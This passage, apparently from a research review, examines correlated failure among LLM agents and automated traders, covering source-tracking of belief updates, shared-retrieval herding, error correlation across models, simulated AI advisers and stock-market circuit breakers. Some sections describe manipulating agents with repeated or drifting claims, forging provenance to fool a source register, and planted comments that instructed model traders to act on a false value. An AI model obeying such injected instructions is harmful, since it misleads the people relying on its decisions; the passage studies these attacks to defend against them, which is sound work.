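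The record must also show which agents read the source themselves. Five separate readings of the contract are stronger evidence than one, and counting them as one would repeat the overcorrection that Shao and colleagues found.

In October 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues proposed building source tracking into the way agents update their beliefs (*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*). They use "belief" to mean a stored commitment that affects what an agent does, whether or not a model believes anything in the human sense.

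When a message arrives, a language model extracts the claim, the evidence for it and the change in belief it seems to call for. The system then traces each source to its origin, which Li and colleagues call its provenance root, and groups sources that share a root. It also scores the evidence and checks for signs of pressure, such as urgency or unsupported repetition. Finally, it accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for verification or rejects it, and records why.

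The largest change it allows at one time is

B = ηQ(1 − u)(1 − r)

where Q is the quality of the evidence, u the agent's uncertainty about the claim, r the amount of pressure in the message and η a number that sets the scale. With η = 1, Q = 0.8, u = 0.25 and r = 0.5, the limit is 0.3. If a message calls for raising the strength of a belief by 0.6, the system raises it by only 0.3. A sender could try to get round this by repeating the message, so the system also compares the total change over time with the total evidence.

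The formula permits a smaller change when uncertainty is higher, which is odd because under Bayes' rule an agent that is unsure should usually change its beliefs more in response to good evidence than one that is nearly certain.

### What has been tested

Li and colleagues tested source tracking on an agent running GPT-4o mini over four rounds of messages. In the 240 harmful cases, the messages repeated claims from a common origin, drifted from what a trusted source had said, or pushed the agent to commit more strongly than its evidence supported. The test also included 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved.

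| Protection | Harmful changes accepted | Legitimate changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| List of approved sources | 24 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Trained classifier | 20 of 240 | 10 of 219 |
| Full system | 0 of 240 | 0 of 219 |
| Full system without shared-origin and history checks | 74 of 240 | 0 of 219 |

Without the checks for shared origins and accumulated changes, the system did no better than the unprotected agent. This is good evidence that those checks accounted for the system's advantage, but Li and colleagues removed them together, so the contribution of each is unknown. The result also partly reflects the study's design. They had matched the harmful and legitimate cases on the number of apparent sources, the support for the claim and the sources' stated reliability, so the system's other scores could do little to distinguish them.

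The approved list failed in 24 cases even though it specified which sources to trust. All 20 of the classifier's failures came from gradual drift in a trusted source. Knowing where a claim came from doesn't protect an agent if the claim changes slightly each time someone restates it.

Much of the proposal remains untested. Li and colleagues want agents to discount a group's agreement when its members depend on the same sources or seem to be coordinating, but their evidence on group behaviour comes from simulations with assumed probabilities, not from teams of language models. They have not tested the system against forged origins or a corrupted register of sources. Either would be serious, because the system relies on the register to determine which statements are independent. A forger who gave five copies of a false claim five different origins could make the system more confident in that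 claim than it would be without a register.

### When agents read the same documents

Agents can also become correlated by reading the same documents, even if they pass nothing to one another. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song (2026) used past minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices to test trading agents that look up documents before they decide. The agents saw identical market data, followed fixed and cautious risk rules, and could not communicate. Song varied only the share of retrieved documents that the agents had in common.

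As the overlap rose from none to all, the mean correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. By the effective-number formula, this lowers the maximum effective number of independent agents from about 25 to about 2.4, however many agents trade. With ten agents, the effective number falls from about 7.4 to 2.1. These numbers describe how much the agents' average action varies, and the results could be different for their average error.

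Reading the same documents made the agents' combined positions more volatile and did not consistently improve their average profits. When their documents did not overlap, the correlation was small even though all the agents saw the same prices, so shared market data can't account for most of the increase in correlation.

Although Song calls the result herding, it came from common input rather than copying. The agents could not see one another's choices, and they traded on past prices, which their orders could not change. Tracking sources would show that two agents had read the same article, but it would not give them different articles to read.

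Agents can form an imitation chain without exchanging messages if they rely on documents that other agents wrote. Suppose one agent writes a market summary and 100 trading agents retrieve it. If the summary contains an error, their trades depend on the first agent's mistake. Their trading records would look the same as if they had all read the same newspaper article, unless the summary included a record of who wrote it and what sources it used.

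## Which kinds of diversity reduce correlated failure

Tracing claims to their sources can show that 100 trading agents all relied on one market summary, but it doesn't make the agents more independent. To make them more independent, a designer can change when agents see one another's choices, which models they run on, or what rules they follow when they act. Each change helps with only some kinds of failure. The most obvious change is to run agents on models from several companies, but this prevents fewer kinds of failure than one might expect.

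### Letting the first agents decide alone

A cascade can settle on the wrong action because copying starts after only a few private signals are visible. Banerjee suggested preventing the first few people from seeing one another's choices. In *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, Sgroi (2002) studied a strategy of this kind, which makes some agents, or "guinea pigs", decide early. A planner might do this for the good of the group. Sgroi argues that firms have a similar motive, and that some promotions are attempts to overcome herding and sell more.

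Suppose nine agents choose without seeing anyone else's choice, and everyone after them sees all nine. Each agent's signal is right 70 percent of the time. The majority of the nine is wrong if at least five signals are wrong, which has a probability of

P(wrong) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k agents out of nine. This comes to about 9.9 percent, compared with 15.5 percent for the unaided cascade.

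Later agents do better still if they reason correctly, because they do not have to follow a narrow majority. If the nine split five to four, a tenth agent whose signal agrees with the four counts the evidence as tied, five to five. It follows its own signal, so its choice gives later agents new information. Agents start copying only when one action is ahead by at least two, and the chain then ends up wrong 6.3 percent of the time.

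| Agents that choose alone at the start | Chance that later agents settle on the wrong action | Expected mistakes among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chain) | 15.5% | 156 |
| 9 | 6.3% | 66 |
| 21 | 1.8% | 24 |
| 41 | 0.25% | 15 |
| 101 | less than 0.01% | 30 |

The agents that decide alone are right less often. In an ordinary chain, the ninth agent would be right 84 percent of the time, because it would probably be copying. Alone, it is right 70 percent of the time. Together, the nine make 2.7 mistakes on average instead of 1.9. The group makes up for these extra mistakes once about ten more agents have chosen, but the nine don't benefit, so people in their position have a reason to look at earlier choices. A software agent won't object to deciding alone, but its owner might if it is trading with the owner's money.

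Too many guinea pigs do more harm than good, as the last row of the table shows. The best number is about 40 for 1,000 agents and only about 110 for a million. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) note in *How fragile are information cascades?* that the best number grows with the logarithm of the group's size.

They also analyse a version for groups that may go on indefinitely, in which agents occasionally decide alone later in the chain as well as at the start, with a probability that shrinks along the chain. With 70 percent signals, their formula gives the agent in position t a probability of about 24/t, so the first 24 always act alone and the 240th does so one time in ten. Later agents don't know which predecessors acted alone, but they can count how many broke with the majority. If the majority is wrong, 70 percent of the lone agents will break with it, compared with 30 percent if it is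 right. Over time, later agents can use this difference to detect a wrong cascade. For a group of known size, putting the lone decisions first causes fewer mistakes. Among 1,000 agents, about 113 would act alone under the formula, and they would make about 34 mistakes between them.

Both schemes still allow some copying, as they should. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) found that agents should still herd, but less readily, if they take account of how much later agents learn from their choices.

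In a related arrangement, judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted in inverse order of seniority, and some US Navy courts still do something similar, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021). This order prevents junior judges from deferring to their seniors' votes. The survey adds that an agent with too much faith in its own evidence can help everyone after it, because its choice reveals what it knows. Hansen and Lee's model traders missed profits by ignoring the crowd, but others could have learned from their choices.

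Having agents decide before they see others' decisions has almost no drawback if they can revise afterward. Agents answering a question can each record a private answer, then see the others' answers and give a final one. This is harder for traders, who can't reverse a purchase as easily.

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues would be a good place to test this, because agents choosing alone ranked the songs consistently. If the first few hundred agents in every world couldn't see the counts, the worlds should all start from similar rankings, and a few lucky early recommendations would matter less. But later agents might still exaggerate that ranking by favoring the songs at the top.

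### Do different models make different mistakes?

Nine agents' choices count as nine separate pieces of evidence only if their errors are independent. Agents that use the same model and read the same evidence may all make the same mistake, even if none of them sees another's answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine language models acting as judges, which made them equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Five judges already gave about 2.0, and adding more similar judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6.

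Using models from different developers does not guarantee much variety in their errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) investigated which models act alike in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Any competent trader buys when the price is below the value, so agreement on that is not a concern. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trading that the gap explained and compared the rest across all 21 pairs of models.

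Pairs of more capable models made more strongly correlated trades, whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' votes in a chatbot comparison. Having the same developer did not significantly affect the correlation. Averaging over any number of models could reduce the variance of this remaining behaviour from 0.021 for a single model to no less than 0.010. By the effective-number formula, even a very large group of such models would be equivalent to about two independent ones.

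The result for developers is weaker than it sounds. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, so if the seven came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a developer, and a modest effect would be easy to miss. The pairs also reuse the same seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 separate observations would. A less capable model may also behave more erratically, which would lower its correlation with any other model, although averaging five answers per scenario should have reduced this problem.

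In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had far more data and did find that sharing a developer had an effect. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly.

| | 71 models (Helm) | 349 open models (HuggingFace) |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected from random guessing | 33% | 13% |
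| Increase if both have the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Increase if both share a base architecture | not measured | 7.6 points |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer in how similar models' mistakes were, while shared origins mattered more on HuggingFace. Both data sets support the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. Some pairs of models made similar mistakes for no known reason. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

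In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated the consequences for job applicants. Every firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent would get no interview anywhere. When each firm picked its model at random from a varied set, about 20 percent got none. Some of the agreement among models is presumably justified, because some applicants don't suit the job. But when one model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

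A low average correlation between pairs of models does not rule out failures shared by all of them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 companies on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 percent, compared with the 2.3 percent that Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs. Neither voting among the models nor picking the best model for each problem could produce the right answer on those 17. The 5.2 percent figure is imprecise because it rests on so few problems.

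In a smaller group of 15 models, Chen found error correlations of 0.53 within a company and 0.46 between companies on an easier set of questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. These figures fit the results from Kim and colleagues. They also fit those from Ross and colleagues, since an effect this small would probably not show up in three pairs. Choosing models from different companies reduces correlated errors only slightly.

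### Choosing models by their errors

Diversity helps when it makes models fail on different questions. Suppose three models each get 10 out of 100 questions wrong and decide by majority vote. If they fail on the same 10 questions with the same wrong answers, the vote fails on all 10. If no two of them fail on the same question, the vote is always right. The models' individual scores are identical in both cases, so a buyer needs to compare their answers question by question.

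*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) shows that models from different companies can make similar errors. The study added a second model to audit the work of others. Contrary to expectation, an auditor from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the models it checked. A large Qwen judge's errors were more similar to those of a judge based on Google's Gemma than to those of a smaller Qwen model. The auditor helped most when one stage used a model that was reluctant to commit and the other used a decisive one. This pattern comes from only six set-ups and two judges, so it may not hold generally.

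Adding a retrained version of the same model is a poor substitute for adding a different model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), adding a second version of a judge, trained the same way from a different random starting point, raised the effective number of judges by only 0.11, much less than an independent judge would have.

### Capable models copy less but err more alike

Hashemi and colleagues found that more capable models herd less, while two other studies, by Ross and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, found that they act or err more alike. These findings are compatible because herding requires seeing other agents' choices, and the latter two studies compared models that could not see one another. A thousand copies of a model that ignores other agents would not herd, but they would all make the same mistake.

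A company that upgrades its agents should therefore expect less copying, but it should also expect a larger share of the remaining errors to be common to all of them. Joint failures may still become rarer, because better models also make fewer errors. Suppose two older models are each wrong 20 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.3. They are both wrong 8.8 percent of the time, so 44 percent of each model's errors are shared. If two newer models are each wrong 5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.6, they are both wrong 3.1 percent of the time, and 62 percent of each model's errors are shared.

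The same point qualifies Ross and colleagues' title. Averaging can't remove the part of the variance equal to the correlation times the variance of one model. This product doesn't necessarily rise with capability just because the correlation does.

In their market simulations, agreement among model traders was harmful when the information they shared was misleading. They mixed traders running on one model with traders who bought and sold at random, and changed the asset's value from 100 to 120 and then to 90. With accurate information, prices followed the value more closely as the share of model traders grew. In other runs, every model trader read eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When every trader was a model, the average pricing error was five to seven times that in a market of random traders. The comments also instructed the models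 to trade on the lower value, so some of the error may be due to obedience rather than poor judgement.

Ross and colleagues did not mix different models in one market, so these runs don't directly test diversity. But all three models went wrong when they read the same false comments, which suggests that mixing them would have offered little protection.

### Advisers with different risk rules

Agents that hold the same views can still act on them at different times. Kohli tested this in October 2026 with the simulated AI wealth advisers described in the first section, which run daily risk checks. The simulated market contains 20 large US companies, and its price changes come from blocks of real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. In the standard case, the advisers manage 5 percent of the market.

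Each adviser's view of a share combines a component common to all AI providers, one specific to its own provider and one specific to its client. The adviser then picks a portfolio and applies its risk rules. Half of the advisers have a volatility target. For a client with 60 percent of their money in shares, the target is 12 percent a year, so if measured volatility rises to 16 percent, the adviser cuts the shares by a quarter. Three in ten advisers halve a client's shares after a loss of 15 percent from the peak. An adviser can have both rules. The advisers' trades move prices roughly in proportion to the square root of the amount traded, and the effect fades as other buyers and sellers return.

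The effective number of independent views follows from how much any two clients' views have in common:

ρ = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

Here h is the share of a view that is personal to the client, c is the share of the rest that all providers have in common, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli sets h at 0.4 and c at 0.48. With the provider shares of September 2026, H is 0.66 and ρ is 0.49, which gives the first section's figure of about two independent investors. Ten providers with equal shares would lower H to 0.1 but raise that figure only to about 3.1, because the component common to all providers would remain.

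Kohli took c from the paper by Ross and colleagues, so the close match between the answer and their figure is not independent confirmation. The value of h is an assumption.

Kohli then changed one feature at a time, keeping the clients and underlying market history the same. The main measure was the most extreme 1 percent of five-day market falls caused by the advisers' own trading. In the standard case, this ranged from 1.4 to 2 percent across sets of runs.

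| Change | Effect on the extreme fall | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | no change | 5 |
| Much more personal views (h = 0.8) | 6% larger | 3 |
| Large random noise in each adviser's views | 12% larger | 4 |
| Trades spread over five days | 24% smaller | 6 |
| Limit on the advisers' combined trading | 35% smaller | 4 |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | 52% smaller | 6 |
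| The last two and five-day trading together | 63% smaller | 4 |

The trading limit applies once the advisers' combined orders reach 20 percent of normal daily volume, and then caps them at 10 percent. It was in force on 14.6 percent of days when used alone, but on only 0.7 percent when combined with varied settings and slower trading, because the advisers then seldom tried to sell that much at once.

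None of the three successful changes had a measurable cost to clients after allowing for risk. The combination reduced the extreme fall by 59 to 70 percent under 14 other sets of assumptions, including stronger price impact and more widespread risk rules.

### Why varied settings and slower trading help

If everyone's risk rule has the same setting, a small market move can trigger them all. The 500 copy-trading followers from an earlier example had stops at 96, and their joint selling pushed the price down by a further 3. Suppose their stops are instead spread evenly from 98 to 92, and the price impact is proportional to the amount sold. Each fall of 1 in that range then triggers a sixth of the followers, whose sales lower the price by 0.5, so the loop gain is 0.5.

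| Price after the bad news alone | Final price, all stops at 96 | Final price, stops from 98 to 92 |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97 | 96 |
| 96 | 93 | 94 |
| 93 | 90 | 90 |

Spreading the stops makes the small fall slightly worse, because some followers who would have held on now sell. It makes the middle fall milder but doesn't change the large one, because everybody sells in the end. In a market where buyers return over time, spreading the stops should help more, because sales on different days do less combined damage.

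Kohli varied the volatility targets, the loss limits and how quickly the advisers' estimates of volatility responded to new prices. Kohli also ran markets in which all the advisers used the same kind of rule, to see which remedy worked best for each rule. When all the advisers had volatility targets, varied settings reduced the extreme fall by 65 percent, and five-day trading reduced it by 19 percent. When they all had loss limits, five-day trading reduced it by 34 percent, and varied settings had no clear effect.

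Kohli explains that volatility rules respond mostly to swings in the whole market, which every adviser measures in the same way. Selling more slowly can't remove those swings, but using different settings spreads out the response. Loss limits already take effect at different times because clients hold different proportions of shares. Each cut is large, however, so selling gradually helps by giving buyers time to return. The copy-trading followers lack that variation because they all hold the same leveraged position.

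Slower trading also had the benefit of reducing turnover in the simulation. With trades spread over five days, advisers turned over about 60 percent of their portfolios a year, compared with roughly 100 percent in the standard case, probably because some signals reversed before a trade was complete. Clients did no worse on average, though a real client might still dislike a five-day sale if the price fell throughout.

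Kohli also replayed seven periods of market stress. When advisers managed 10 percent of the market, their trading deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points. The combined measures reduced this to about 2.5 points, with a margin of error just as large. In 2008, the advisers' trading slightly raised the market's lowest point, because they had sold early and were buying again before the bottom. The danger is greatest in fast crashes, when many risk rules take effect within days.

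### What more providers can and cannot do

Provider diversity didn't reduce the market-wide falls because the advisers' views mostly move money from one share to another. If a million clients all prefer Apple to Ford, they buy Apple and sell Ford, and the market as a whole hardly moves. The market falls when they all cut their total holdings at once, as the risk rules require, and changing the provider doesn't change those rules.

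When advisers held strong opinions, more independent views even made the falls somewhat larger. Under the square-root rule, an extra sale moves a share's price less if its orders are already far out of balance. Suppose one share has an excess of 9 units of buying and another has an excess of 9 units of selling. Selling one more unit of each lowers the first price by √9 − √8 = 0.17 and the second by √10 − √9 = 0.16. If both shares start out balanced, the same sales lower each price by 1. Shared opinions create large order imbalances, which reduce the price falls from the common selling. When Kohli made price impact proportional to sales, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, so it is not a reliable protection.

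Provider diversity matters much more when one provider makes an error. Kohli simulated an error that made advisers using one provider too pessimistic for five days. A false document or a faulty data feed could cause such an error. When that provider served 80 percent of the advisers, the market fell by up to 105 basis points, or 1.05 percent. When it was one of ten equal providers, the market fell by 19 basis points. In that case, only a tenth of the advisers received the error, and the rest had no reason to sell until prices moved.

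Kohli also recommends model diversity to reduce crowding, where many clients buy or sell the same share at once. But diversifying providers reduced crowding by only about 5 percent among advisers with strong opinions, compared with 15 percent for more personal views, and had no measurable effect among advisers with ordinary opinions.

Adding random noise to each adviser's views made advisers differ, but it cost clients money and did not clearly reduce extreme falls. Independent noise mostly cancels out across thousands of clients, and it leaves the risk rules as synchronised as before. It also makes each adviser trade on views that change for no reason. At the highest level of noise, advisers replaced their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, and clients lost the equivalent of 2.26 percentage points of return a year. Smaller amounts of noise also cost clients money but had no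 clear effect on extreme falls. The largest amount deepened the falls, and Kohli does not isolate why.

### How far to trust the simulation

Kohli's advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. A real adviser might override its risk rule, explain a loss to a worried client or change its advice after reading the news. The 20 shares are all large and easy to trade, so the results don't cover bonds, small companies or crypto-assets, where the same sales would move prices further.

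Other investors appear only as a formula for price impact. In a real market, some would buy when the advisers sold too cheaply, and others would sell ahead of the advisers. Spreading a large sale over five days could help those who sell ahead, since it gives them more time to notice the pattern. Portfolio insurers had a similar problem in 1987, when their backlog of sales became predictable.

The work also comes from a single author and a single simulation, and the 14 variations test the simulation's settings more than its structure, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The direction of the results is more convincing because the mechanism is simple. Accounts sell together when their rules require it, regardless of who supplied their opinions.

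### Matching the diversity to the failure

| Kind of diversity | Failure it reduces | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent early judgement | Later agents copying a few unlucky early choices | Errors that the early agents share |
| Models that fail on different questions | A fault in one model or provider | Hard questions and false information that mislead every model |
| Different risk rules and slower trading | Many accounts selling at the same moment | The mistaken views behind the trades |

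Adding the wrong kind of diversity helps little. When Kohli added ten equal providers and more personal views to the successful combination, it reduced the extreme fall by 62 percent, compared with 63 percent without them. Likewise, if one agent's note leads a team to misread a contract, the agents need to read the contract separately. Staggering the times at which they act on the note would only delay the mistake.

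Errors that reach every provider are the hardest to contain. In Kohli's simulation, false information that affected all providers lowered the market by 122 basis points with one dominant provider and 128 with ten equal ones. With varied risk rules, slower trading and the limit on combined orders, the market fell by 64 basis points because fewer advisers sold at once, even though they were just as wrong.

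## Circuit breakers, trading halts and kill switches

Kohli's limit on the advisers' combined orders is a simple circuit breaker, a rule that pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. It depends only on how much the advisers trade, so nobody has to judge whether their views are right. US stock exchanges have had such rules since 1988. Unlike most of the remedies in the previous section, circuit breakers have therefore been used in real markets, with mixed results.

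### The parts of a breaker

A designer has to decide what to measure, how far it may move, what will stop, for how long, and how activity will restart. US stock markets have two kinds of breaker:

| | Market-wide breaker | Single-share price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Fall in the S&P 500 index since the previous close | Gap between a share's price and its average over the last five minutes |
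| Threshold | 7, 13 and 20% | 5% for most large companies, 10% for most others |
| What stops | All US shares and share options | That share |
| Length of pause | 15 minutes at 7 and 13%, rest of the day at 20% | Five minutes, which the exchange can extend |
| Restart | Auction in each share | Auction in that share |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms prepared for the SEC, sets out the market-wide rules. Market declines of 7 and 13 percent can each halt trading only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m.

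The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets the price bands for individual stocks. If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the last five minutes, nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If sellers are still offering shares at the lower limit after 15 seconds, the stock's main exchange pauses trading.

Because the band moves with the average, it catches sudden falls better than steady ones. A share that loses 1 percent a minute is only about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, or 3.5 percent if the average is slightly out of date, so it can lose 10 percent in ten minutes without triggering a pause.

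Exchanges have changed the market-wide thresholds several times, usually because the old ones had just worked badly. The first thresholds were set in points on the Dow Jones index, and the lower one was 250 points, which in 1988 meant a 12 percent fall. By October 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but share prices had risen so much that this meant a fall of only 4.5 percent. The breaker tripped on 27 October at 2:36 p.m. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then moved to thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the Flash Crash of 2010 the market fell about 9 percent without tripping the breaker, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

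### 24 August 2015: more than a thousand pauses

Fears about China's economy led to heavy selling when US markets opened on Monday 24 August 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of an SEC staff study of that morning. The most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down 7.8 percent by 9:35, but by 9:40 it was above its opening price.

A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 would have halted the whole market, but the official index was never down by more than 5.2 percent. It used prices from each company's main exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. For the others, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so a reasonable threshold was applied to an out-of-date measurement.

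The single-share breaker had the opposite problem. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), it paused trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold baskets of shares. Those 327 products were paused more than three times each on average, while 80 percent of all exchange-traded products were never paused.

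Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price near the value of its holdings, but they can hardly do this when many of the holdings have not opened or when trading in the fund itself keeps halting. According to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, claimed that market makers often stayed out of the auctions meant to restart trading. If he was right, a pause could lead to a poor reopening price and then to another pause.

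Stop-loss orders also did badly. One financial adviser's orders were set to sell after a 15 percent fall but sold at a loss of about 30 percent. The New York Stock Exchange later stopped accepting such orders, according to its *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. The exchange also began extending a halt when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance.

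A share that doesn't trade in the opening auction has no opening price, so the price bands that trigger pauses need another reference price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses fell by more than 75 percent after the exchanges changed how they chose that price.

### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would close the market for the day (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*).

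Both levels tripped on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. After the 15-minute halt, the index's loss grew from 5 percent to 7 percent in seven minutes. On 7 January both tripped again, and the whole session, including the halt, lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same day.

Two design choices look wrong even without a theory of how investors react. The first threshold was tight for a volatile market. Where prices typically move 2.5 percent a day, a 5 percent fall is only twice the usual move, but where they typically move 1 percent, a 7 percent fall is seven times the usual move. The second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, so anyone who still wanted to sell when trading resumed had reason to hurry. SEC staff had already criticised the American breaker of 1997 for having its two levels too close together.

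We can't tell from the episode how far prices would have fallen without the breaker. There was bad news that week, and some of the selling would have happened anyway.

### The four American halts of March 2020

The current US levels first tripped as COVID-19 spread. All four halts were at the 7 percent level.

| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
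| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt, but it never reached 13 percent. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. All the index's shares resumed trading within 15 minutes of each halt's end, and quoted prices soon fluctuated no more than on other volatile days that spring. This is weak evidence that the halts calmed the market, because volatility usually subsides after a burst anyway. The group was also judging rules that its own members ran.

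Its report is more useful on what happened between markets. The futures exchange heard about each halt on a conference call and halted its own trading manually, about a minute late. Some 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades. On three of the four mornings, index futures had already hit their overnight limit of 5 percent, so traders could not see how low the market was likely to open. The futures exchange has since widened that limit to 7 percent. It also reopens futures five minutes before shares after a halt, which gives traders a price to go by.

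### Does a nearby halt speed up selling?

Investors who expect a halt may sell early to avoid getting stuck, and their selling can cause the halt. Traders call this the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues showed how it can arise even when nobody panics.

Their model has two groups of investors who disagree about what the market is worth. Suppose the optimists think it is worth 100 and the pessimists 90, and the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth. In normal trading the price is 99, the average of the two values weighted by wealth. The optimists borrow to buy more shares, which is safe enough while they can sell quickly if bad news arrives. They can't sell once the market closes, so they have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before then. The price has to fall to 90 for the pessimists to be willing to buy them.

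If each group had half the wealth, the normal price would be 95 and the drop would be only 5. The effect is therefore strongest when pessimists have little money, even though they would then hardly affect the price on an ordinary day.

As the price approaches the threshold, a halt becomes more likely and the optimists cut their borrowing in advance. This lowers the price and makes it more volatile, which further raises the chance of a halt. The model also implies that price records from before a breaker existed will understate how often it will halt trading, so a designer who relies on them may set the threshold too tight.

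In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues), a breaker closes the market for the rest of the day. The lower US levels halt trading for only 15 minutes, so the real effect is probably smaller. The 2017 version also assumes there are no mistakes or shortages of buyers for a breaker to fix. The published version (2024) allows for speculation by irrational investors, and a breaker can then do good on balance if such speculation matters more than investors' need to share risk.

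### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

To test the model, Chen and colleagues measured how trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020 changed as the market approached its next threshold. Trading volume rose, volatility rose at an increasing rate, and large moves became more likely to be falls. Vereckey explains these results in plain language in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*.

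However, very bad news would produce much the same pattern without any breaker. The market also rarely came close to the threshold. From the start of the current rules until the Working Group reported in 2021, the index fell by 6 percent or more on only five days, all between 9 and 18 March 2020. On three of those days, it had fallen more than 7 percent within six minutes of the opening, mostly because of overnight news. 18 March was the only day with a long approach to the threshold followed by a halt, as the fall began around 10:45 a.m. and took more than two hours.

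Studies of price limits on single shares offer some support for a magnet effect. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares that hit their upper price limits during a market collapse. By one measure, the magnet effect was six times as strong when the index was within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) found that large investors in China pushed shares up to their daily limit and sold them the next day. That is also a magnet effect, but it comes from a profitable trading strategy rather than from fear of being unable to trade.

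The Working Group saw no magnet effect, or rush to sell as a halt approaches, in March 2020. It noted that the market fell 6.07 percent on 11 March without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and that after the halts it settled at various levels that seemed unrelated to the 13 percent threshold. The strongest evidence is the low on 16 March, which was less than a percentage point short of 13 percent. However, the falls after a halt are weak evidence of whether investors had rushed to sell before it.

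A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders traded less aggressively just before the March 2020 halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect predicts. It also found that returns were steadier and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

Both sides may be right about different markets. A threshold that ordinary news can reach gives investors a reason to plan around it, but ordinary news rarely moves the US market by 7 percent. The MWCB Working Group counted only 16 days between 1962 and 2021 when the S&P 500 fell that far below its previous close.

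### What a pause can do

A pause can give buyers time to arrive, which lowers the price impact of each sale and therefore the loop gain, κ. If κ is 0.8, automated reactions turn a 2 percent fall into a 10 percent one. If the pause attracts enough buyers to halve the price impact of later sales, κ falls to 0.4, and the same shock would grow only to about 3.3 percent. The five-second pause in 2010 may have worked this way.

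*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared trading around the March 2020 halts with suitable controls. It found that the halts brought in buyers, especially for the shares that had fallen most, which supports the argument for halts. But the halts also made shares more volatile and costlier to trade just after reopening.

A pause also gives people time to find a mistake, such as a false report or a faulty program, but this helps only if someone is looking for it and can correct it before trading resumes. A pause does not remove the reason for a sale. In 1987 the portfolio insurers still had shares to sell when futures trading restarted, and they went on selling.

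Hui Chen, one of the model's creators, is not convinced that the 2020 halts were needed. He told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of a malfunctioning market as the threshold approached. He recommends watching for such signs directly, for instance in how trading is working, rather than relying on price alone. A market can fall 7 percent in an orderly way if the news is bad enough.

### How many language-model agents does it take to cause a crash?

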